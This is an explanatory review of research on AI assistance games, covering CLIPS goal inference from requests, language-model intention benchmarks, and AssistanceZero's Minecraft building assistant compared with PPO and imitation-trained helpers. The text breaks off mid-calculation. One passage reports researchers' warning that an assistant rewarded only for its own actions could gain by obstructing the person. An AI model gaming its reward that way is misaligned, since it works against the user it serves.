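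A canteen example shows why this is difficult. A customer's mood changes daily, and the customer can press one of ten buttons. The assistant assigns each button one dish from a menu of 50, and each dish suits some moods. The customer and the assistant want the ten dishes that satisfy the customer on the most days, but there are about ten billion possible sets. A quick method is to choose the dish that suits the most days, then keep adding whichever dish suits the most of the remaining days. Each new dish adds less than it would have alone, because earlier dishes already cover some of its days. When returns diminish like this, the quick method always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

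Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that repeated assistance games have the same diminishing returns. Their learning methods run efficiently and, in the long run, achieve at least 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The average shortfall from that level roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, or fourfold if the person and the assistant agree on a shared code at the start.

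They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that algorithms using random choices could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP. The limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant in an ordinary kitchen may do far better than 63%. But it rules out an efficient general-purpose learner that comes close to the best result in every assistance game.

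Their proof also suggests that the person should change habits rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly when those habits do change. But the person in this model is another algorithm, which reviews all past preferences, works out a good policy for both sides, and carries out its own part. The assistant also learns exactly how much reward each of its responses earned, which real users seldom tell it.

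In all these games, the person also knows from the start what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Their robot helps someone with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options to collect as much reward as possible. They point out that inferring preferences from choices can fail when people are still learning what they like. Suppose a new employee tries the left-hand coffee machine on the first two mornings. A robot that assumes people choose nearly optimally concludes that the employee prefers that machine's coffee and brings them a cup of it every day from then on, so the employee never finds out that the other machine makes better coffee.

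## Literal commands against commands read in context

In most of these small worlds, the assistant only watched what the person did. Real users also say what they want, and an assistant could simply obey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well that works. They compared literal assistants, which carry out a request in any way that fits its words, with a pragmatic assistant called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which interprets the request using the speaker's likely goal and situation.

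Thirty of the 55 test problems take place in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a person and a robot take turns moving. The board holds four coloured gems, and the person wants one of them. Locked doors often block the way. Each key opens one door of its colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems. The person usually takes a few steps and then makes a single request, such as "Can you get the red key?"

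### From plan to sentence and back

CLIPS models how the person came to make the request. It assumes that the person picks a gem and plans an efficient way for both players to reach it, including who fetches which key. They then start on their own part of the plan, expecting the robot to do the rest, and at some point mention part of the plan aloud. To simulate what they mention, the model takes the plan's next few moves, keeps only the steps worth mentioning (picking up keys, handing them over and opening doors), and selects up to three at random. A language model then estimates how likely someone with those steps in mind would be to word the request this way.

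To infer the goal, CLIPS runs this model for every gem and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{moves, words}) \propto P(g)\; P(\text{moves} \mid \pi_g)\; P(\text{words} \mid \pi_g).$$

Here $g$ is a gem, $\pi_g$ is the joint plan for reaching it, and all gems start out equally likely. The formula includes only the person's moves.

Suppose gem A requires the robot to bring a red key, gem B requires a red key and a blue one, and gem C requires only a blue one. The person asks for a red key. Someone who wants A has nothing else to ask for, so the request has probability 1. Someone who wants B could mention the red key, the blue key or both. If these are equally likely, the request has probability ⅓. Someone who wants C would not ask for a red key, so the request has probability 0. If the person's moves so far fit A and B equally well, the request makes A 75% likely. But if the moves are six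 times as likely for someone who wants B, then B is 67% likely, and the robot has reason to bring the blue key too, even though the person asked only for the red one.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. In one test problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the more likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. Suppose the probability that the person wants the blue gem is ⅔, and the cost of reaching it is 10 through door 2 and 12 through door 3. If the person wants the green gem, opening door 3 has a cost of 12, and opening door 2 has a cost of 50 because they can't reach the gem. The expected cost is then 23.3 for door 2 and 12 for door 3, so the robot opens door 3.

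Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and serves only that goal. It opened door 2 in 66% of runs. Across all the problems, its cost to the person was 8% higher than that of CLIPS in the gridworld and 33% higher in a simulated household.

### One red key or two

The literal assistants also use a language model, but only to match the request to a command that the robot could carry out, such as handing over a red key, without considering the person's goal. If several keys fit the command, the "naive" assistant picks one at random, and the "efficient" one picks whichever takes the least effort. In the gridworld, the literal assistants stop helping after carrying out the command, and the person finishes alone.

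In one problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. Both literal assistants bring one key, and the person has to fetch the other. CLIPS brings both, because the red gem is the likely goal, every plan for reaching it uses two red keys, and someone with such a plan might well mention only one.

In the gridworld, the person could speak only once, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that further requests would make the goal too easy to infer. A real user would probably ask for the second key, and so avoid some of the extra work that the literal assistants left to the person.

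The other 25 problems use VirtualHome, a household simulator, and 10 of them include more than one request. The person might be laying a table, preparing a salad or stew, or serving drinks, and each scenario has 6 or 12 possible goals. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each.

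In the table below, precision is the share of the assistant's chosen actions that belonged to the best way of helping. The person's cost is the total cost of their own actions, relative to that total with CLIPS. Two of the assistants are cut-down versions of CLIPS, one inferring the goal only from the person's words and the other only from their moves.

| Assistant | Gridworld precision | Gridworld cost | Household precision | Household cost |
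|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Infers goal from words only | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| Infers goal from moves only | 0.43 | 1.46 | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| Literal, efficient | 0.65 | 1.58 | – | – |
| Literal, naive | 0.58 | 1.52 | – | – |
| Literal, household version | – | – | 0.64 | 1.54 |

In the gridworld, CLIPS's advantage comes mostly from how it interprets the request, rather than from watching the person. The words-only assistant receives the same request as the literal ones, but it considers which goals would lead someone to make it. This raises precision from 0.65 to 0.90 and cuts the extra effort for the person from 58% to 18%. In the household, neither the request nor the person's actions are enough alone. The request for forks and knives doesn't specify how many, and from three plates alone, the assistant can't tell whether the person wants cutlery,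 bowls or nothing more.

The moves-only assistant looks weak partly because the main test fixed each assistant's belief about the goal at the moment it started to help. In a second test, the assistants kept updating their beliefs as the person moved, and the moves-only assistant's extra cost fell from 46% to 9% in the gridworld and from 33% to 4% in the household. So a spoken request helps most at the start, before the person's moves reveal the goal.

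### How far the result reaches

In these tests, a program played the person and behaved much as CLIPS assumes people behave. It followed a joint plan for its true goal and gave up on the robot only when the robot's behaviour looked ten times more like random movement than like help. Real users plan less well. In one gridworld problem, the person's moves were a poor way to reach the gem they wanted. CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently gave the wrong help.

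The goals were also few, and the researchers listed them in advance. CLIPS checks every combination of goal, plan and possible command, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks down when there are many more of each. CLIPS could not ask which key the person meant.

The problems favoured interpretation in context, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote them to include vague and incomplete requests. The results show how much a literal reading hurts performance when a request is unclear, but not how often real requests are unclear. Other choices helped the literal assistants. When the person said "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?", the gridworld versions received only the part addressed to them. They also used a language model that was better than CLIPS's at matching words to commands.

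To check the results against human judgment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed gridworld problems to 100 people, who earned bonuses for correctly choosing the gems the person in each problem might want and the best way for the robot to help. CLIPS's choices of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the average answer, compared with 0.47 for the efficient literal assistant and 0.54 for the naive one. A typical rater's correlation with the average was 0.87. People therefore seem to read requests in context, much as CLIPS does. But the raters were bystanders, so their answers do not show whether CLIPS would save a real user any effort.

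### Language models on the same puzzles

The original study also tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. Given a picture of the board and the same instructions as the raters, it had a precision of only 0.39. It invented labels for objects and misjudged which gems were behind which doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspected that such a model would do much better with a symbolic description of the board.

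Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, gave language models text versions of 16 of the same boards, with 20 requests of their own. With seven worked examples and some extra rules, GPT-4o identified the speaker's goal in 85% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 in 80%. Fifty-two students averaged 80% after seeing only two examples. With the same two examples, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. One problem repeats the case of the missing red key. The speaker asks for "a red key for this door" but needs two, and the students recognised the goal 84% of the time.

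By 2025, reading the board from a picture was no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 30 two-player puzzles of this kind. OpenAI o3's judgments about which gem the player wanted correlated at 0.81 with human judgments, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4V had scored 0.10 in the 2024 study, which used a different set of puzzles.

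Ying and colleagues also built a system in which Gemini 2.0 Flash only translates the rules and pictures into a formal planning problem. A separate program then infers the goal by Bayesian reasoning, as CLIPS does. This raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.78, so a weak model can do well when another program does the inference. In a one-player version with an unfamiliar rule, that a key could open every door of its colour, the combined system's correlation was 0.75 and o3's was 0.52. These scores measure agreement about goals, and a model that names the right gem could still choose the wrong key.

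### Requests in a crowded house

A home robot would face far more goals than four gems or a dozen table settings. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023) built a much larger test, *HandMeThat*, with 10,000 text-based episodes in simulated homes, each typically containing more than 200 movable objects. They drew the goals from household tasks annotated by people, and their templates can produce over 300,000 goals. In each episode, a simulated person works towards a goal, stops partway and asks the robot for help. For example, someone who has moved fruit from the fridge to the countertop asks for "that one on the table", meaning the knife they need to slice the fruit. The programs that the designers first trained on the benchmark succeeded less than 20% of the time.

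The second version of the benchmark has four levels. At level 1 the request is clear. At level 2 the robot has to infer the goal from what the person has been doing. At level 3 it also has to consider the person's choice of words. Suppose there are books all over the room, and the sofa has one book and the room's only coat on it. Someone who says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" probably wants the book, because they could have asked for the coat without saying where it was. At level 4 the available information doesn't determine what the person wants. For example, any fruit would complete the picnic, but the person wants an apple.

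Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, used this version to test whether a robot does better if it works out what the person is asking for before planning its actions. They trained small neural networks from scratch and also prompted GPT-4 Turbo. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (October 2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, tried the same style of prompting with GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

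| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Small network, straight to actions | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Small network, intention first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, straight to actions | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-5, intention first | 81 | 18 | 8 | 7 |

Inferring the intention first helped the small network at every level, and helped GPT-4 Turbo by 5 to 11 percentage points on the levels where the request was ambiguous. Both versions of the network had the same information about each episode, but the intention-first version also learned from labels giving the true meaning of each request, which may explain part of its advantage. The GPT-4 Turbo comparison avoids this problem because it involved no training.

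The small network also beat people at levels 3 and 4, but this result reflects the benchmark more than the network's ability. One program generated all the requests, so a network trained on thousands of them can learn which goals the program tends to generate. A robot in an unfamiliar home would not have this advantage. The scoring can also penalise sensible guesses. GPT-4 Turbo handed a radish to someone making soup, on the grounds that some soups contain radish, but this counted as a failure because the benchmark's goals do not link radish with soup.

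GPT-5's lower scores do not show that it understands requests less well than GPT-4 Turbo, because Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used their own selection of 400 episodes, different worked examples and a different measure of success. They mainly tested whether a model does better with an automatically written description and picture of each step than with instructions to infer the intention first. GPT-5 succeeded in 29% of episodes either way, and they found no reliable difference for any of the four models. They did not test GPT-5 on the plain text without either aid, so their results cannot show whether inferring the intention first still helps a model that already reasons before answering.

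### Speakers who leave out too much

Newer models read simple requests in context without special prompting. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave three of them building instructions with a detail missing. For instance, a model is told to stack three blue blocks and then to stack "two blocks" beside them. The natural assumption is that these should be blue as well. GPT-5.1 made the expected assumption 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%.

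Those figures are for a speaker who omitted a detail only when the context supplied it. A second speaker also omitted details when the context pointed to the wrong answer, as it did in 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the correct structure after every attempt, so they could learn not to assume that the context supplied what she left out. GPT-5.1 still made that assumption 79% of the time, Gemini 70% and Claude 92%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported lower confidence with this speaker, but when the models could ask questions, none asked her many more than it asked the reliable speaker.

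CLIPS would face a similar problem, because its model of the person assumes that everything they say comes from a sensible joint plan. In the red-key problem, that assumption lets the robot bring a second key. If the speaker is careless, the same assumption can lead the robot to fill in a detail wrongly.

Household agents can also depend on context they do not need. *VagueBench* (2026) reports that agents built on vision-language models can fail at a task when the instruction omits nonessential details. In contrast to CLIPS, the proposed remedy keeps the agent to the goal in the instruction and discourages it from relying on unstated assumptions about the context.

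## How AssistanceZero trains an assistant for an unknown building goal

CLIPS considers every possible goal, which works for four gems or a dozen table settings. Someone building in Minecraft could want any of about 10<sup>400</sup> structures, too many to check one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game with this many possible goals and found that a standard training method produced an assistant that hardly helped. They developed AssistanceZero, which trains a neural network to predict the blueprint cell by cell and uses the predictions to plan.

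### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types (including air). Both players act at every step and have unlimited blocks. In another version of the game, players have to collect their materials first, but an assistant could then help just by fetching blocks, without knowing anything about the house.

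Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, but that total seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which only the other version allows. Without those actions there are about 12,000, because a player could in principle place any of the ten block types in any of the 1,100 cells, or break whatever is there. Most are impossible at any given moment, since players can reach only nearby cells and cannot break air.

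The blueprints are houses from CraftAssist, a dataset whose creators asked participants to build any house they liked in Minecraft. A blueprint can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8 cells, which leaves a gap of one block on every side, so Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit. They kept separate sets of houses for training and testing.

The person sees the blueprint as a transparent overlay on the game. The assistant sees the blocks, both players' positions and who last changed each cell, so it can distinguish a gap that nobody has filled from one that the person has just made.

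The reward for each step is the progress that the two players make. If $d(s,\theta)$ is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the grid $s$ into the blueprint $\theta$, and $s'$ is the grid after the step, then

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise progress, but their rewards of +1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones match the formula above. They are inconsistent about a player putting stone in a cell where the blueprint has a plank, which earns −1 under the general rule but 0 in an appendix.

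A block counts the same whichever player places it, so the reward does not directly measure the person's effort. Two players building at once still score more than one player building while the other watches, because they save time. The discount factor is 0.95, so a correct block counts for only about half as much if it comes 14 steps later, and the game ends after 1,500 steps even if the house is unfinished.

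### Why the standard method failed

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant by having it practise with a fixed human model, in this case a program that imitates recorded players. They started with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant plays many games, and PPO makes its actions more likely if the reward that follows is higher than expected. PPO does not simulate what might happen next. A PPO builder that had the blueprint finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. The first assistant trained with PPO, which did not have the blueprint, contributed nothing.

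One reason is that an untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly. If one in ten is right, placing a block gives an average reward of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, while standing still gives zero. PPO therefore makes placing blocks less likely well before the assistant has learned which placements are good. Once the assistant has almost stopped building, it gets little further evidence about where blocks belong.

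Useful placements are also hard to recognise from the reward. A block with a 70% chance of being right gains $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average, but it loses a point 30% of the time. The total reward that PPO learns from also includes everything the person does afterwards. Suppose that total has a standard deviation of three points. The assistant would then have to try the same placement in the same situation about 225 times before its average benefit was twice the standard error, but with this many possible grids, the same situation hardly ever comes up twice.

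Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO fails because it has to use this noisy signal to learn which house the person wants while also learning how to help build it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several changes, including rewarding the assistant only for its own placements and removals, which eliminates the noise from the person's actions. Without this change, the assistant either avoided building or kept placing and breaking the same block. But they warn that with it, the assistant could gain by obstructing the person, and that such training no longer solves the assistance game.

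Another change gave the assistant an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block wherever the blueprint had one. This signal faded out over the first two million steps. With both changes and no memory of earlier steps, the best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house.

The experiments also tried training the PPO network to predict the blueprint as a side task. Adding this task to the best version reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%, though it should have helped if PPO's only problem were that it could not learn the goal from the reward. PPO still chose actions by trial and error and did not use the predictions to work out which block to place. Small differences between PPO versions may not mean much, however, because what appears to be the same setup scored 3.5% in one set of results and 0.0% in another.

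### Predicting the person and the blueprint

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, using the game's rules to determine the position after each move and the winner at the end. A building assistant cannot work out the next grid or the reward from rules alone, because the next grid depends partly on what the person does and the reward depends on a blueprint hidden from the assistant.

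AssistanceZero fills these gaps with predictions. A single neural network processes the history of the game so far and has four outputs, called heads.

| Head | What it outputs | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each action the assistant could take | To decide which actions to try first |
| Value | The expected future reward | To score the point where a simulation stops |
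| Goal prediction | For each cell, a probability for each block type | To estimate the reward for placing or breaking a block |
| Human-action prediction | A probability for each action the person could take | To simulate the person's next move |

The goal head outputs ten probabilities for each cell, 11,000 in total, so it never has to list the huge number of possible houses. Because the reward adds up cell by cell, these probabilities are enough to calculate the average reward from any single block.

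The goal head's predictions do not show how cells depend on one another. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be three or four blocks high. The goal head can give every block in the fourth row a 50% chance, but it cannot express that the row will be either all there or all missing. The network makes new predictions after every step, which compensates for this limitation. In an example video from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps to break the others.

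### One decision, step by step

AssistanceZero chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs repeated simulations and keeps a record of how well each action turned out. During training it runs 100 simulations before every action. In each one, it chooses the assistant's action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $Q$ is the average result of the action in earlier simulations, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum covers all of the assistant's actions, and $c$ is a constant that Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1. The second term is large for actions with a high probability under the policy head, but shrinks as the search tries them. The search therefore starts with the actions the policy head rates most probable and shifts towards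 those with the best average results in simulation.

After choosing an action for the assistant, the search samples the person's move from the human-action head, computes the new grid and estimates the reward from the goal head. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not yet visited. The value head then estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses the total to update the average for every action along the way.

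Suppose the assistant is standing next to a half-built wall. The goal head gives a 70% chance that the next cell should contain stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, so placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of 0.4. If the assistant were 95% sure which block belonged in another cell within reach, placing that block would have an expected immediate reward of 0.9, and the assistant would do better to place it first.

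Now suppose that there is nothing else to do and that the person's next move will reveal whether the block belongs there. Waiting, then placing the block only if it is right, gives an expected reward of $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. Placing the block now, then breaking it on the next step if it is wrong, gives $0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.685$. Under these assumptions, acting at once is better whenever the block is more likely to be right than wrong.

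A wrong guess loses little reward overall because removing the wrong block earns back the lost point. The assistant and the person earn that point even if the person has to remove the block, so the reward includes no penalty for the interruption. An assistant trained on this reward may therefore guess more readily than some users would like.

One hundred simulations cannot cover every possible placement, so AssistanceZero first chooses a type of action, such as placing a block, and then the cell and the type of block.

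It also reduces the noise in its reward estimates. Suppose the person's next move raises the probability of stone from 70% to 90% in half of the simulations and lowers it to 50% in the other half. If the search scored the assistant's block after that move, it would record 0.8 half the time and 0 the other half. The average would still be 0.4, but the average of a few simulations could easily differ from that. The search therefore uses the probability from before the person's move and records 0.4 every time. For a block that the person places, it uses the probability from after the move, because the person's decision to place it there is evidence that it belongs.

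After the simulations, the search gives each action a probability proportional to $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of times it tried that action. If it tried three actions 60, 30 and 10 times, their probabilities are about 70%, 25% and 5%.

### What the network learns from

In each training round, AssistanceZero plays 64 steps in each of 256 games, stores them, and trains the network on a sample of recent play. After 500 rounds, it has played about 8.2 million steps. Playing this much in Minecraft would be slow, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast.

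Each update reduces a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. For a stretch of $n$ steps it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\;&\lambda_{\text{policy}}\, D\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi\big) + \lambda_{\text{value}}\,\big(\hat V - G_t\big)^2 \\
&- \lambda_{\text{goal}} \log \hat p(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{prev}}\, D\big(\hat p(\theta) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_{\text{action}} \log \hat p(a^H_t)\Big].
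\end{aligned}
$$

All the network's outputs depend on the history up to step $t$. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The $\lambda$s are weights. AlphaZero uses only the policy and value terms.

The policy term moves the policy head's probabilities towards those that the search produced. If the search gave placing the stone a probability of 70% and the policy head gave it only 40%, training raises the head's probability for that action. The next search then starts from better probabilities.

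The value term compares the value head's estimate $\hat V$ with $G_t$, the discounted reward that the pair later earned. Its weight is 0.01, so an estimate off by five points adds 0.25 to the loss.

The goal term checks the goal head's prediction against the real blueprint, which is available during training. If the goal head assigns the correct block a probability of 70%, the penalty for that cell is 0.36 before weighting. At 10%, the penalty is 2.3. The action term checks the predicted next move against the person's actual next move in the same way. The goal term has a weight of 3, and the action and policy terms each have a weight of 1.

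The remaining term penalises the goal head for moving away from $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the prediction it made when the game reached that step. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the head tended to overfit to the most recent houses it had trained on. This is probably because a game can keep the same house for more than 20 rounds of training, so the network repeatedly trains on the same few hundred blueprints. The term's weight rises from 0 to 30 during training, so the head can change freely early on.

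The goal and action terms give AssistanceZero much clearer feedback than PPO gets from the reward. After each step, AssistanceZero can compare the network's predictions with the correct contents of 1,100 cells and with the person's actual move. PPO has to learn from a reward that is noisy because it depends on the person's choices as well as the assistant's. AssistanceZero's value term has the same noise, but the network can learn to recognise houses without relying on that term.

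### Results with a simulated builder

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses that were not used in its training. In the table, the person's actions are placements and removals, and the last column subtracts the assistant's mistakes.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
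| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and trained to choose the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 21% fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. Assuming the person built everything the assistant did not, the person's share of the house fell from 70.8% to 52.8%. So about two-thirds of the assistant's work replaced the person's, and the rest went into parts of the house that would otherwise have stayed unfinished.

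The simulated person was the same program that the assistants had trained with, so the results measure how well each algorithm learned to help a familiar partner. The program also built more slowly than real participants, who completed 95% of a house alone in 20 minutes, leaving an assistant much less room to raise the total.

The PPO assistant also trained for fewer steps than AssistanceZero, about 4.9 million compared with 8.2 million, according to the appendix. AssistanceZero also ran 100 simulations before each action. More training might have helped PPO somewhat, but it had settled into building very little, so the smaller number of steps probably does not explain most of the gap.

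### Removing memory, the prediction penalty and search

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained versions of AssistanceZero with one part missing. In these tests, the full version built 25.2% of the house and the person took 154 actions. Without memory, the assistant's share fell to −0.6% and the person's actions rose to 192. The current grid shows who last changed each cell, but evidently the network could not infer the person's goal from that alone. PPO did slightly better without memory, perhaps because it had never learned to use evidence about the goal.

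Removing the penalty for changing predictions lowered the assistant's share to 18.1% and raised the person's actions to 167. The evidence for this effect is weaker because both shares have a margin of about five percentage points and the two ranges overlap.

Turning off the search during the test made no measurable difference to the assistant's performance. The assistant normally ran 20 simulations per action in tests, roughly as many as a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card can complete while Minecraft runs in real time. Without them, it acted directly on the policy head's probabilities. The search therefore matters because it produces good examples for the policy head to learn from during training, and the assistant's advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation when it acts.

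This also means that the trained assistant can help without using its explicit prediction of the blueprint. The policy head does not receive the goal head's probabilities, but both heads use the same underlying network, which training has shaped to recognise houses, so information about the goal can still influence the action.

### What the method depends on

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best possible assistant, though Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe it as performing well in practice. They offer methods that come with proofs, but the running time of those methods grows with the number of possible preferences, which rules them out for a game with 10<sup>400</sup> goals. AssistanceZero avoids this problem because every blueprint is a grid of the same size, and each cell has one of ten known values.

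Most requests to a chatbot have no such grid. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot be applied when the conversation and the goals are in natural language. AssistanceZero's goal head would need a fixed set of features to predict, and its human-action head would need a fixed list of possible replies. Their own assistant considers only the few intentions that a language model proposes, so it can miss what the user wants.

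## What the Minecraft building comparison found

PPO and AssistanceZero are two ways of solving the same assistance game, so comparing them can't show whether a designer should use an assistance game at all. To find out, Laidlaw and colleagues built two more assistants, modelled on how companies train coding tools and chatbots. They compared both with the AssistanceZero assistant using a simulated builder, and then compared one of the two with AssistanceZero using 16 people.

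### Two rivals that learned by imitation

The first rival assistant works like autocomplete. Coding tools such as Copilot start from a model trained on huge numbers of files, each in effect a record of someone solving a programming task. No similar collection of building sessions existed for Minecraft, so Laidlaw and colleagues made one. They simulated 10,000 sessions, using a program that imitates recorded players to build from blueprints. They then removed the blueprints from the data and trained a neural network to predict the builder's next action without them. To predict well, the network has to learn what houses usually look like, so it does some goal inference. But its training doesn't reward it for helping the builder.

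The helper acts on these predictions only when it is confident. It raises every probability to the power of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and rescales them so they add up to 100%. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that the person will pause and a 3% chance to each of 30 blocks. After rescaling, the chance of pausing is 65%, so the helper mostly stands still even though the person is 90% likely to place something. If the network instead gives a single block a 90% chance, the helper places it almost every time.

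The second alternative, the SFT assistant, is the first network with further training to copy an experienced player who was helping other people build. The data for this training came from nine recorded sessions. The player could not see the blueprint or talk to the builder, and had to work out what house to build by watching them work, as the AI assistants do.

Training settings matter a lot with so few recordings, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations, varying the starting network, the length of training, the learning rate and how strongly the assistant favoured likely actions. Some versions also trained on altered recordings in which, for example, planks replaced all the stone. The researchers ran each version through 100 games with a simulated builder, tested the best 20 again over 1,000 games, and chose the one that built the largest share of the house.

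The best version kept most of the pretrained network but relearned from scratch how to choose actions, which makes sense because a helper should not just do what a builder does. It also used the longest training and the lowest learning rate tested, so a wider search might have found a slightly better version.

### A quarter of the house

For the main simulated test, Laidlaw and colleagues used a different simulated builder, which combines imitation with planning and builds at about the pace of real people. The AssistanceZero assistant had trained with this builder.

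| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained (autocomplete) | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

The rival assistants saved the simulated person four or five actions, which is too few to distinguish from zero. AssistanceZero saved 66, or 27%. Its margins of error are about three times as wide as most of the others, which would fit a test of roughly 100 games, although the paper reports 1,000 for every assistant. Even with those margins, the difference in actions saved is far too large to be due to chance.

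Most of this help replaced work the person would otherwise have done. If the person built everything the assistant did not, their share of the house fell by 23.4 percentage points, from 90.0% to 66.6%. The assistant built 26% of the house, so about nine-tenths of its work replaced the person's. In the earlier test against PPO, where a slower simulated builder left more of the house unfinished, the proportion was about two-thirds.

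### The same house five times

The study with real people left out the pretrained assistant. Each of the 16 participants was given a different house from the test set. After a practice round, they built it four times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. The expert was an experienced player from the researchers' institution who was not an author of the paper. According to the project page by Laidlaw and colleagues, none of the helpers, including the human, had seen the houses before.

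The researchers balanced the order of the conditions and kept the study single-blind by not telling participants which helper they had. Some participants may still have guessed which helper was human from the way it moved and built.

| Helper | Average helpfulness (1–5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT assistant | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

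The AssistanceZero assistant's rating was about 60% of the way from the SFT assistant's to the expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it both as nearly as helpful as the expert and as leaving a sizeable gap. The second description seems closer, since its rating of 3.1 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. The SFT result is clearer, because its interval is well below the other two and participants commented that the assistant was not helpful at all.

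Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05). The average reduction appears only in a chart. The result comes from a one-sided test for a decrease, which makes significance easier to reach than in a two-sided test. Suppose the 16 participants needed 10% fewer actions on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error would be 5 points, so the average change would be 2.0 standard errors below zero. That would be significant in a one-sided test, which requires about 1.75 standard errors with 16 people, but not in a two-sided test, which requires about 2.13.

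A one-sided test is defensible when researchers expect a decrease, but an assistant that misplaces blocks can also increase the person's work. The evidence that AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions real people took is therefore weaker than the evidence that they found it more helpful than the SFT assistant. The study measured effort in actions, not time, so it does not show whether anyone finished sooner.

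### One broken block

Participants were most impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break several others that were wrong for the same reason, as in the video of the stone walls built one block too high.

A calculation shows why one break can be enough. Suppose the assistant was 70% sure that the walls should have a fourth course and has laid all 20 stones of it. A person who wants that course might break one of its stones by mistake in 1% of steps, while a person who doesn't want it might break one in 20% of steps. After one break, the probability that the course belongs there is

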